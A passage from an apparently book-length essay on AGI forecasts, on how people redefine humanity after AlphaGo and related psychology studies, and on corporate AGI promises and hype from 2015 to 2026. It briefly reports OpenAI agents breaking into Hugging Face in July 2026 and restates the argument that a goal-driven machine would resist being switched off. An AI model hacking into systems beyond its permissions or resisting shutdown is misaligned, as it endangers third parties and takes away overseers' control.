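Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who had made them:

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
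|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small but seem to differ. People who expect AGI soon are probably more likely to choose to work on it, and working on it may also make them more hopeful. AI Impacts also found that people who volunteered a prediction in public tended to give dates about ten years earlier than similar people who answered surveys.

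Armstrong and Sotala thought all such dates deserved much more uncertainty, because nobody had ever built such a machine and forecasters got no feedback on their guesses. They especially doubted the reasoning of Moravec and Kurzweil that AI arrives once computers are fast enough. That reasoning holds only if no new insight is needed, and nobody can say when an insight will come. Their criticism was fair, but the dates they collected, with a median of 2030, have aged surprisingly well.

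## How people redefine the human when machines advance, from AlphaGo to 2026

Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, lost a six-game match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in May 1997, by 3½ points to 2½. He had beaten an earlier version of the machine the year before. This time he won the first game, resigned the second in a position he could probably have drawn, and lost the last in 19 moves. Deep Blue's patient play in the second game seemed to him so unlike a computer's that he suspected a human grandmaster was helping it. IBM denied this, refused a rematch and retired Deep Blue. In 1998 Kasparov played a match in which both sides could consult a computer, and he remained the world's highest-rated player until he retired in 2005.

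Go seemed too hard for a machine like Deep Blue because it has far too many possible positions to search. AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind, narrowed the search with neural networks that had learned which moves look promising and which positions tend to win. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. According to *Is AI Making Mastery Obsolete?*, Lee had predicted that he would win.

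People still talk about the 37th move of the second game. Dean (2026) recalls in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the commentators almost unanimously said no human would play it, and that DeepMind's engineers found the estimated chance of a human doing so was 1 in 10,000. Lee thought for more than 12 minutes before replying, and went on to lose. He said he had taken AlphaGo for a probability calculator until he saw that move, and added, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." One of the engineers called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program". Dean, who teaches this branch of AI at Cornell University, basically agrees with the engineer. But Lee and the engineer could both be right, because Lee was judging the move and the engineer was judging the code.

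Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36. According to CNN (2019), he said that even if frantic effort made him number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He thought his single win against AlphaGo was probably due to a bug. By then, a version of AlphaGo that taught itself had beaten its predecessor by 100 games to none (The Jakarta Post, *Go grandmaster says computers cannot be defeated*, 2019). Lee could still have earned a living by beating other people, but by his own account he could no longer reach the top.

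Many other professionals kept playing and studied the machines. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's preferred move. Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and these new moves were good more often than earlier new moves had been. Because a program rated the moves, the results partly measure how far people had come to agree with programs like it, although its ratings are a reasonable measure of quality because it plays better than any human.

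Go players improved but did not catch up with the machines. *Ten Years After Lee Sedol* (Lee Bok-jin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the top-ranked human, Shin Jin-seo, lost the first of three games against the program KataGo. Lee Sedol argues in Seoul Shinmun's *Lee Sedol on the Tenth Anniversary of the AlphaGo Match* (2026) that AI also widened the gap between players, because the best ones make the best use of it. But he told Jang (2026), in *The More You Use AI, the More New "Human Moves" Appear*, that Go shows how quickly people improve when they learn from AI.

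In Yeon's *"I Too Lost My Job to AI"* (2026), Lee also says that he lost his job to AI and that there is no need to panic. He believes that people set the direction and the philosophy, while AI has overwhelming ability within limited areas. This may describe current AI well, but before 2016 many people would have counted top-level Go among the human strengths.

### Why a rival group matters

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, two psychologists then at Stanford University, became interested in these reactions while AlphaGo was beating the top players. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports their observation that people who discussed the news often seemed defensive and soon turned to what AI couldn't yet do. To explain this, Santoro and Monin used social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s to account for conflict between groups.

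The theory holds that people think of themselves as members of groups as well as individuals, and get some of their self-esteem from those groups. They judge a group by comparing it with others, so they want their own to be both different and better. Even a trivial distinction between groups can produce this wish. In 1971 Tajfel and his colleagues told schoolboys in Bristol that they belonged to a group that preferred the painter Klee or to one that preferred Kandinsky, then asked them to divide money among anonymous members of both groups. The boys often accepted less money for their own group if that put it further ahead of the other.

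A rival group can threaten this self-esteem by outdoing people's own group at something they take pride in. It can also do so by becoming so similar that the boundary between the groups blurs, which psychologists call a distinctiveness threat. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, measured this threat by asking people how much they agreed with three statements, including that the development of robots "blurs the boundaries between humans and machines".

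According to the theory, members of a threatened group can leave it, compete harder or change the comparison. People can't easily leave humanity, and competing with Go programs is hopeless. Xu and colleagues therefore expect people to change the comparison, a response known as social creativity. Someone who has lost to a machine at Go could protect humanity's standing by saying that love matters more than Go, that Go never mattered much, or that people still play it better than other animals.

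All this assumes that people see AI as a rival group, and they may not. *Beyond the Machine*, a review of research on how people humanize AI, mentions findings that participants identified about equally with human and AI conversation partners. It leaves open whether people sort AI into groups the way they sort each other. Someone could also be proud of AlphaGo because people built it. *Beyond Overlap*, which introduces a scale for how far people include AI in their sense of self, cites evidence that people who identify more with AI feel less threatened by it, though other research has found no direct effect.

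### The AI Effect

Santoro and Monin (2023) tested the theory in five studies with 5,111 people. They sorted 20 human traits into two lists of ten. The traits they classed as shared with AI were logic, computation, memory, prediction, following rules, language, communication, and the ability to recognize faces, pick up sounds and measure temperature. Those they classed as distinctively human were having culture, beliefs, a sense of humor, desires, a personality and relationships, being moral, being spiritual, feeling happy and feeling love. When they checked the lists with 200 people, participants rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 traits, but the gap was small for the shared traits and large for the distinctive ones.

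Santoro and Monin then gave about 400 people an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and another 400 an article on the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone rated how essential each trait is to being human. Those who read about AI gave the distinctively human traits higher ratings than those who read about trees. Santoro and Monin call this the AI Effect, and they found it again when they only told people that AI was improving. They also tested whether any humanlike portrayal of a nonhuman thing would have the same effect, and whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

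An experiment with 400 people in each group can reliably detect even a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small by the usual standards in psychology. A reliable result in a sample this size therefore doesn't mean that anyone's idea of humanity changed much.

Santoro and Monin had also expected people to downgrade the traits that humans share with AI, but participants didn't. Santoro told Simmons that people "didn't say logic is less central to human nature" just because humans are no longer the best at it. This differs from the moving criterion, because participants still valued logic as a human trait while giving more weight to love and personality.

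The AI Effect looks like social creativity, but it could also occur without people feeling threatened, because "essential" has two senses. A trait can be essential to being human because people can't do without it, or because it sets them apart from something else. Lungs are essential in the first sense but don't distinguish people from cats. Someone who has just read about AI may think the question is about how people differ from AI, and relationships are then a better answer than memory.

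The experiments also took place in the months before ChatGPT became widely known, Santoro and Monin say in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Chatbots now make jokes and seem to have personalities, so people might no longer consider humor distinctively human. Santoro and Monin wonder whether people will get used to AI's advances or keep finding new differences between humans and AI.

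### Does thinking become less human?

Xu and colleagues found almost the opposite in three experiments with 920 people in China. They used a common division of the mind into agency, the capacity to think and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. In the first experiment, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, another read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner still had very little, and a third read nothing. All three groups then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans).

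The average rating was 4.65 among people who had read about capable robots, 5.20 among those who had read about limited ones, and 5.01 among those who had read nothing. In the next experiment, Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison and added ratings for capacities such as having desires and emotions. In the last experiment, they tried to vary the distinctiveness threat directly by telling some participants that robots' behavior was enough to show humanlike agency, and others that it wasn't, because robots and humans work in fundamentally different ways.

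| Experiment | Agency: capable robots or high threat | Agency: limited robots or low threat | Experience: capable robots or high threat | Experience: limited robots or low threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (240 people) | 4.65 | 5.20 | not measured | not measured |
| 2 (350 people) | 4.85 | 5.27 | 6.12 | 6.19 |
| 3 (330 people) | 4.63 | 4.84 | 6.21 | 6.16 |

Ratings of agency, the threatened trait, fell each time, while ratings of experience hardly changed. Santoro and Monin had instead found that ratings of the threatened traits stayed the same and ratings of the others rose.

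Xu and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in method. Earlier researchers had asked about traits such as computing and detecting sounds, which people have long associated with machines and may never have considered very human. This explains only part of the difference, because Santoro and Monin's list of shared traits also included language and logic, and both teams' lists included communication. Xu and colleagues have a better explanation for the results on experience. All participants in their second experiment read about robots of some kind, which may already have made feelings seem more important to them. The average ratings were also above 6 out of 7, which left little room for them to rise.

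The two teams also sorted the traits differently. Santoro and Monin counted being moral as a distinctively human trait, while Xu and colleagues counted morality as part of agency. Morality was therefore in the group of traits that rose in one set of experiments and in the group that fell in the other.

The samples may also matter. Xu and colleagues recruited Chinese adults online, averaging about 29 years old, and used ChatGPT as an example. Santoro and Monin tested their participants before ChatGPT was well known. Attitudes toward AI differ between countries, and Xu and colleagues say others need to repeat the work elsewhere.

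I think these differences matter less than the scale, but that judgment needs an argument.

Xu and colleagues asked participants whether an ability is more essential for humans or for robots, so a rating can fall because the ability has come to seem more important for robots. A person who reads that ChatGPT can plan may decide that planning is essential for robots too, and still think it just as essential for humans. Every average rating stayed above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so participants on average still saw agency as more essential for humans.

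The evidence that threat caused the fall is also weaker than it looks. In the second experiment, people who read about capable robots reported more distinctiveness threat (5.10 against 4.09 out of 7), but this threat statistically accounted for only about a fifth of the fall in agency ratings. In the third, the texts meant to vary the threat also told people whether robots have humanlike agency. That information could change the ratings even for people who didn't feel threatened.

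Xu and colleagues therefore show that people see agency as less exclusively human when machines seem to have more of it, but not that people consider it less important in humans. A study could test this by combining Xu and colleagues' articles with Santoro and Monin's question, which doesn't mention robots.

### Why feelings seem safe

People in both sets of experiments continued to treat feelings as central to being human, probably because they don't believe machines have any. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated the minds of 26 AI systems and other entities. They rated AI's agency between that of inanimate objects and ants, and considered ChatGPT no more capable of pleasure and pain than a rock.

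This doubt seems to have deeper causes than the limits of today's chatbots. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes research in which people credited a "digital human" with only about half as much sentience as a biological one, even though the two had exactly the same capacity for suffering and pleasure. They may believe that feeling requires flesh and blood, or a soul. If so, they would not fully accept the patients whom Moravec wanted to move into computers, however convincingly those patients behaved.

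Using a chatbot may weaken this confidence. pilyoung's *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, a psychologist's summary of an experiment, reports that after exposure to ChatGPT, participants doubted that either the ability to act or the ability to feel is unique to humans. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, reading about robots did not make participants doubt that the ability to feel is unique to humans.

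### Machines that seem to feel

If machines seem more human, people might seem less so. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, tested this idea by drawing on assimilation, in which thinking about one example changes how people judge a whole category. For instance, people who have just thought about a politician involved in a scandal trust politicians in general less. Kim and McGill reasoned that people mentally group humans with machines that seem to have feelings, but still credit those machines with less of a mind than a human has, which lowers the average for the whole group.

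In one experiment, 195 people watched a video of Atlas, a humanoid robot, either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance rated it as having more of a mind. They were also slightly more willing to support replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms and tracking their every movement (3.04 against 2.64 on a seven-point scale). Most people in both groups disliked these ideas.

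In another experiment, 280 people read an article saying either that AI could understand and even "feel" emotions or that it couldn't. They then placed AI and an average person on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a mature human). The article about emotional AI raised AI's position from about 27 to 41 and lowered the average person's from 83 to 78. Participants then read about harsh working conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose between an Amazon and a Costco gift card, which they would receive if they won a draw. Among those who had read about emotional AI, 65% chose Amazon, compared with 52% of the others.

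Kim and McGill described three fictitious AI services to 651 people: a therapist that responds to subtle emotions, a program that makes complex medical diagnoses, and a simple survey tool. The therapist led people to see others as less human than the survey tool did (3.12 against 2.86 on a seven-point scale of dehumanization). The diagnostic program, which was described as intelligent but not emotionally responsive, did not have this effect (2.92).

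These effects are modest, and Kim and McGill measured them within minutes. They also don't contradict the AI Effect, because Santoro and Monin asked which traits make someone human, while Kim and McGill asked how much humanity people have. Someone could decide that feelings are the essence of being human and still see less feeling in strangers. But distinctiveness threat doesn't explain Kim and McGill's results well, because the pattern remained when they accounted for how threatened people felt by the robot.

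### Human-level and superhuman machines

Kim and McGill also found a reversal. They expected a robot with extreme powers to make people seem more human by contrast. People tend to judge themselves as more athletic after comparing themselves with a moderately athletic person, but less athletic after comparing themselves with Michael Jordan, who is too extreme to belong to the same category.

In one experiment, 451 people saw either a dancing robot or a parkour robot, and half of them were told that it could also see infrared, ultraviolet, X-rays and heat. Without these powers, the dancing robot produced more dehumanization than the parkour robot (3.32 against 2.99). With them, it produced less (2.83 against 3.16). The added powers apparently made the dancing robot seem so unlike a person that people seemed more human by comparison.

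The experiment is weak evidence that AGI will unsettle people more than superintelligence because AGI resembles them and superintelligence will not. X-ray vision is a sense that humans have never had, so nobody's pride depends on it, whereas a superintelligence would be better than people at reasoning, science and other things they already value. The extra senses also didn't change how much of a mind people thought the robot had, and they reduced dehumanization only for the dancing robot.

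Human-level and superhuman machines may be troubling for different reasons. A machine that matches people blurs the boundary between human and machine, while one that far exceeds them leaves the boundary clear but ranks people below the machine. Kasparov's suspicion in 1997 that a grandmaster was helping Deep Blue shows how blurred the boundary already was. Lee Sedol's complaint about an entity that cannot be defeated concerns rank. Yet people still play chess and follow human championships, even though chess programs have been far better than any human for years. An experiment could separate the two reasons by describing the same system, doing the same intellectual work, either as equal to the best humans or as far beyond them, and then measuring how blurred the boundary seems to people and how far they feel they have fallen in rank.

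### Threat without rejection

People can feel that robots threaten human distinctiveness and still like them. In an experiment in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), participants led to believe that robots could have conscious minds saw a greater threat to human distinctiveness than a comparison group did (5.06 against 4.08). But they also expected to be more comfortable in shops and restaurants with robot staff, and were more interested in having a robot companion. They did not see a greater threat to jobs or safety, so their greater concern about distinctiveness was not just a concern about work.

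AI's creative work can even make people more confident. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, Reich and Teeny ran 11 experiments with 6,801 people. Participants saw a joke, drawing, poem or story, were told that either generative AI or another survey participant had made it, and rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they could do better. Both groups saw the same work with different labels.

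| Work | Confidence when the label said AI | Confidence when the label said human |
|---|---|---|
| Joke about an antidepressant | 3.71 | 3.24 |
| Pencil drawing of a hand | 4.07 | 3.00 |
| Poem by Robert Frost | 3.74 | 2.91 |
| Story about rain | 5.00 | 3.90 |
| Cartoon caption | 3.77 | 3.05 |
| Factual paragraph about rain | 3.05 | 3.03 |

People were more confident that they could outdo Robert Frost when they thought AI had written his work. They were also more willing to try writing themselves. After reading the story about rain, 23.5% of those who thought AI had written it were willing to write one, compared with 14.5% of those who thought a person had. Their confidence may not have been justified, because in the cartoon experiment, participants who had seen an "AI" caption rated their own captions as funnier, but three judges who didn't know which label each person had seen found no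 difference.

Reich and Teeny explain this by social comparison. People think AI is worse than humans at creative work, so comparing themselves with it is flattering. They don't think this about factual writing, where the label made no difference. But in the main experiments everyone saw a work labelled as either AI's or a person's, so the AI label may have raised people's confidence, or the thought of a talented fellow participant may have lowered it.

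This flattering comparison depends on a low opinion of AI, which could change. Reich and Teeny collected their data between June 2024 and February 2025. In two further experiments, people became less confident when told that the creator, whether AI or human, had more emotional depth or authenticity. If people come to think that AI writes better stories than they do, its stories may discourage them as a talented person's do.

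People may also have a low opinion of AI's art because they want to protect creativity as a human trait. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) reviews evidence that people are generally bad at telling AI's creative work from human work, but like a work less once they suspect or learn that AI made it. Their preference for human work is strongest when the work is meant to express something about a person. Wounded pride could explain this preference, but so could an ordinary view of art as communication. A love letter also means less to a reader who learns that a human stranger wrote it.

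Other recent work suggests that pride in being human is only part of the reaction to AI. *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (2025) finds that people who believe more strongly in human uniqueness are less willing to use generative AI, but that the emotional side of dealing with AI matters more to their attitudes. People with this belief also tend to worry about AI, and either could have led to the other. *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat*, which covers six studies of humanlike AI, has a similar limitation. Participants answered questions about threats to human uniqueness only after saying whether they would work with the AI, so the paper treats the link between perceived threat and willingness as a correlation.

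### From threat to attention

One explanation of the attention to AGI is that people are defending their uniqueness, and the AI Effect is what one would expect if they are. The evidence that AI troubles people for reasons other than income is mixed. People in *Anti Robot Speciesism* saw some robots as a threat to human distinctiveness but not as a greater threat to jobs, yet they were more comfortable with those robots.

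None of these experiments measures whether the threat makes people read, write or worry more about AGI. Most concern robots, chatbots or AI in general. Because the researchers chose what participants read, the experiments can't show who would have looked for an article about AI on their own. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a clinical review, lists confusion about the boundary between humans and machines as a form of anxiety about AI, but the list doesn't show how common it is or whether it makes people follow the subject more closely.

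People who feel threatened by AI might also avoid reading about it. Turing thought that people who dreaded thinking machines would prefer to believe them impossible. Researchers could test for avoidance by giving participants an article that either blurs the boundary between humans and machines or leaves it clear, then letting them choose what to read next. If those who felt more threatened chose articles about AGI more often than the others did, a perceived threat to human uniqueness would explain some of the attention AGI receives. If they chose other topics, that attention would have to come from people who feel less threatened, or from another cause.

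## Companies, investors and the charge of hype, 2015 to 2026

Much of what people hear about AGI comes from the companies trying to build it. These companies raise money based on their claims about the future, so critics suspect them of creating hype. But they also see their systems before anyone else does, and may be reporting what is coming.

### How AGI became a corporate goal

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They wrote that it was hard to imagine how much good or damage human-level AI could do. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, thinks such hopes and fears reinforce each other because both present AI as supremely capable.

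OpenAI made AGI its official aim in its charter of April 2018. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves dates the term's move into the mainstream to that year. The charter includes an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, if that project shares OpenAI's values and cares about safety.

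Microsoft invested in OpenAI the following year, and their agreement gave the term AGI legal consequences. Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology only up to the point where OpenAI's board decided that the company had built AGI. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*, a leaked agreement between the companies tied the term to whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. That test measures profit rather than ability, so a sufficiently profitable advertising program might qualify as AGI.

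Altman therefore had to choose his words carefully. In February 2025 he wrote that "systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view", as quoted in The Irish Times' *AI is already a focus of endless delusion, magical thinking* (2025). In a footnote, he said he did not mean to reinterpret the definitions in the Microsoft agreement. That October, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI.

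By then several companies had named superintelligence as their target:

- Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with "one goal and one product".
- Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond it, at superintelligence.
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta announced in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight". Eighteen months earlier he had said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI.
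- Microsoft formed a superintelligence team in November 2025, a month after its new agreement with OpenAI left it free to pursue AGI alone.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" to help them reach their own goals, and Microsoft promised a "humanist" one that would stay under human control. Both companies described a tool, but they used a word for an intellect that would outthink people at nearly everything. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI because it is associated with science fiction and hype, and writes about "powerful AI" instead.

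### How a promise becomes an obligation

A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared picture, backed by institutions, of the future a technology is expected to bring. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the idea in 2009 by comparing nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials presented the state as the responsible regulator of a technology that might get out of control, while South Korean officials presented nuclear power as a means of national development. Each picture included a view of how people ought to live and who should be in charge.

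Emilio Barkett applies the idea to AI companies in *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026). He argues that they now describe futures for AI as governments once did for nuclear power, but without having to answer to voters for them.

A related field, the sociology of expectations, studies how such promises affect funding and work. Researchers attract funding by promising a technology, and the funding then obliges them to deliver it. If delivery takes longer or costs more than they expected, they have to renew the promise or make a bigger one to get more funding.

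OpenAI's history follows this loop closely. Its founders expected donations to fund it, but these came to only about $130 million. In 2019 OpenAI said it would need billions of dollars for computing and set up a company that could pay investors. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in.

| Date | Money | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Donors pledge $1 billion | OpenAI owes them no financial return |
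| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion | Microsoft becomes OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider |
| January 2023 | Microsoft commits $10 billion | Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its own products |
| April 2025 | SoftBank leads a round of up to $40 billion, valuing OpenAI at $300 billion | SoftBank can invest less if OpenAI does not restructure as a for-profit company by the end of the year |

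OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The next month Altman wrote that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and that he expected annualized revenue to exceed $20 billion by the end of December. Commitments that large make sense only if AI becomes far more valuable than it was then.

Altman also repeated the promise as the investments grew. He made his January 2025 statement on superintelligence about two weeks before he announced Stargate, a $500 billion data center project, at the White House, and three months before the SoftBank round. In June, while the restructuring was still unsettled, he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, as Lindsay recalls.

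This timing is weak evidence that funding drove the statements. OpenAI was raising money or negotiating with investors almost continuously, so nearly anything Altman said would have come around the time of a deal. Investors also had more than promises to consider, since ChatGPT had become a sensation two months before Microsoft committed its $10 billion. In August 2025 Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", which he would have had less reason to say if the term was attracting investment, though by then he could promise superintelligence instead.

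Safe Superintelligence is a clearer case, because it had nothing to sell. The AI Now Institute cites a report from March 2025 that the company was already worth $30 billion. Its investors were paying for a promise, but they had some reason to trust it, because Sutskever had helped create the methods behind today's AI.

The loop can also make a promise come true, because money buys computers and researchers, which produce better models. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. The loop therefore explains why company leaders keep talking about AGI, but we cannot tell from it whether they are wrong.

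### Two essays by two chief executives

Altman published *The Intelligence Age* on September 23, 2024, and Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* the following month. Barkett compared the two essays and found four rhetorical moves in both.

Amodei and Altman both distance themselves from hype and then make enormous predictions. Amodei says he is put off by AI leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", but he predicts the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. Both men present the technology as the next stage of history. Altman traces history from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age, and sums up decades of disputed research in the words "deep learning worked".

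They admit risks but don't change their forecasts to account for them. Altman concedes that people will lose jobs, then points out that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. Barkett also says that both make their companies seem indispensable, without mentioning investors, revenue or competitors, by describing futures that depend on what their companies make.

Altman's essay is about 1,000 words long and states its claims flatly, while Amodei's is at least ten times as long and full of qualifications. Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of experiments, the need for data and the laws of physics. He estimates that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. Barkett thinks such numbers make a guess look like a calculation, and notes that Amodei is open to a figure of 1,000 years.

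The essays support some of this reading better than Barkett's own examples do. Altman warns that without enough infrastructure, AI will become a scarce resource that people fight wars over and that mostly serves the rich. He is asking for chips and electricity, which OpenAI badly needed, but presents the request as a concern for peace and equality.

Barkett is less fair to Altman about inevitability. He says Altman leaves out the human choices behind deep learning, but in the next sentence Altman describes a choice to spend more on it, saying that it "got predictably better with scale, and we dedicated increasing resources to it".

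Barkett also claims that Amodei expects AI to secure the permanent triumph of liberal democracy, which Amodei calls an "eternal 1991". But Amodei writes that he sees "no strong reason" to believe AI will favor democracy and peace, and that it may well improve propaganda and surveillance. He describes the eternal 1991 as an optimistic outcome that would be very difficult to achieve. These doubts meet Barkett's own test for a real qualification, which is that it narrows the claims that follow it.

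A more general problem is that Barkett's method can fault a chief executive whether he ignores the risks, which is hype, or discusses them, which Barkett can call a qualified acknowledgment. Barkett attributes the rhetorical moves the essays share largely to the position of companies at the forefront of AI, though he allows that imitation and market pressure may contribute. But Good had already called such machines necessary and Vinge had called them all but inevitable, and neither had an AI company to promote. Altman and Amodei may have picked up this way of writing from earlier work on the subject. Barkett also acknowledges that he has no evidence about how readers responded to the essays.

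### Deep hype, myth and conspiracy

Belsunces Gonçalves uses "deep hype" for promises so large and so far off that nobody can check them yet. Ordinary hype is about a product and fades when the product disappoints, but deep hype has no deadline that could pass and disappoint people. The vagueness of the word "general" also helps sustain the hype, because each investor can imagine a different use for the machine.

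Belsunces Gonçalves offers the companies' dates as evidence. Shane Legg of DeepMind said in 2011 that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Altman wrote in 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and Amodei that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that AGI would begin to arrive in 2030. Belsunces Gonçalves believes that changes in the predicted dates often follow funding cycles and competition.

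These dates come from four people talking about different things, so they don't show anyone moving a deadline. Legg repeated his estimate in 2023, twelve years after he first made it. The dates are also fairly easy to check. Two to three thousand days after Altman's essay falls between early 2030 and late 2032. The account of deep hype fits promises about colonizing the galaxy much better than it fits forecasts of what AI will be able to do within a few years.

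The AI Now Institute makes a stronger criticism, calling AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed concerns about AI's harm to the climate. Schmidt said that people aren't organized well enough to solve climate change, so the better bet is to build more data centers and let AI solve it. This kind of argument can justify almost any expense or harm, because the promised benefit has no limit. To support it, Schmidt would have to say how much a given data center improves the chance of a solution, and how AI would get governments to adopt it, since even a superintelligence might design an excellent climate policy that nobody agrees to.

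The institute also notes that the United States has spent money on a similar promise before. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI. The program did not meet its goals.

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*, 2025) that AGI is a myth. He traces it to three mistaken beliefs: that machine intelligence can be unlimited, that machines will have human desires such as self-preservation, and that superior intelligence brings unlimited physical power.

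Mueller's objections succeed against careless versions of the idea, but most definitions of AGI require only the human range of abilities, not unlimited ones. Bostrom's argument also doesn't depend on machines having human desires. A machine with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't reach the goal if it were off. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were very far from omnipotent, but they showed that software without a body can do damage through a network.

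In October 2025 *MIT Technology Review* published *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an article by the journalist Will Douglas Heaven. Heaven writes that believers in AGI, like believers in conspiracy theories, have a scheme flexible enough to survive failed predictions, think they have seen a truth that others miss, and hope it will save them from the troubles of the world. He says the parallel is inexact and that he doesn't mean to dismiss the field's real achievements.

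Belief in AGI is flexible in the way a conspiracy theory is. AI researchers missed their predicted dates for decades, and many kept the belief and changed the date. But a conspiracy theory usually also explains why outsiders can't see the evidence, whereas anyone can give a chatbot a problem and check the answer. The believers' predictions about what machines would do have also been coming true.

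### Who gains from the warnings

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". He argues that company leaders who warn that AI could destroy humanity make themselves indispensable as its guardians. In his view, presenting AI as inevitable also discourages people from asking whether anyone should build it. He adds that this talk draws attention away from the harm AI already does.

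His best evidence is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The nonprofit board, whose duty was to humanity rather than investors, fired Altman over doubts about his candor. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned within days, and most of the board members who had fired him left. The board turned out to have much less power than OpenAI's structure suggested. But the episode is weak evidence that Altman's warnings gave him his power, since he also had the support of his staff and his largest investor.

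O'Sullivan says that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are those who are building it. But many prominent people who warn about it have no AI to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Yudkowsky wants the companies to stop. The AI Now Institute replies that such warnings help the industry anyway, by making its products look powerful. This may be true, but the institute gives little evidence of how investors and customers respond to the warnings.

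The critics also disagree about what companies want from the warnings. Marc Andreessen says some executives want regulation that keeps out competitors, while O'Sullivan says the role of guardian brings them "minimal regulation". A California bill that grew out of the warnings tested both claims in 2024. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) report that the Center for AI Safety, which had organized a famous warning about extinction, helped to draft it. The bill would have required safety testing and made companies legally liable for catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Anthropic cautiously favored it after getting amendments, and the governor vetoed it.

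Altman's requests to government changed as OpenAI grew. In May 2023 he asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful AI. Two years later he told senators that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies release their systems. This supports the suspicion that commercial interests affect what he asks of governments, but not that he invented the danger.

Bareis and colleagues also give O'Sullivan some support. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little to back them, but not much about infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Their sample is limited to papers found in two academic databases in September 2024, and they point out that most of the debate takes place in blogs, books and commentaries.

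Altman and Brockman's proposal of November 2026 doesn't fit O'Sullivan's account very well. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that they want AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, though in 2021 Altman had called the coming technological change "unstoppable".

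The proposal does not settle the question of power, because the companies would agree on the limits among themselves. They would also have to agree on a measurement. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company that promises to accept limits gives up nothing until it signs an enforceable agreement.

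### Which criticisms have aged well

In November 2026, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's research was speeding up, whereas one would expect companies to exaggerate their progress if AGI were mostly hype. METR had seen internal data and estimated that Anthropic's pace of improvement had roughly doubled for well-specified tasks.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and had every reason to impress investors. Yet it told them in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research based on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. The estimate has limits, since much real work is not well specified. Outsiders also can't check it fully because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

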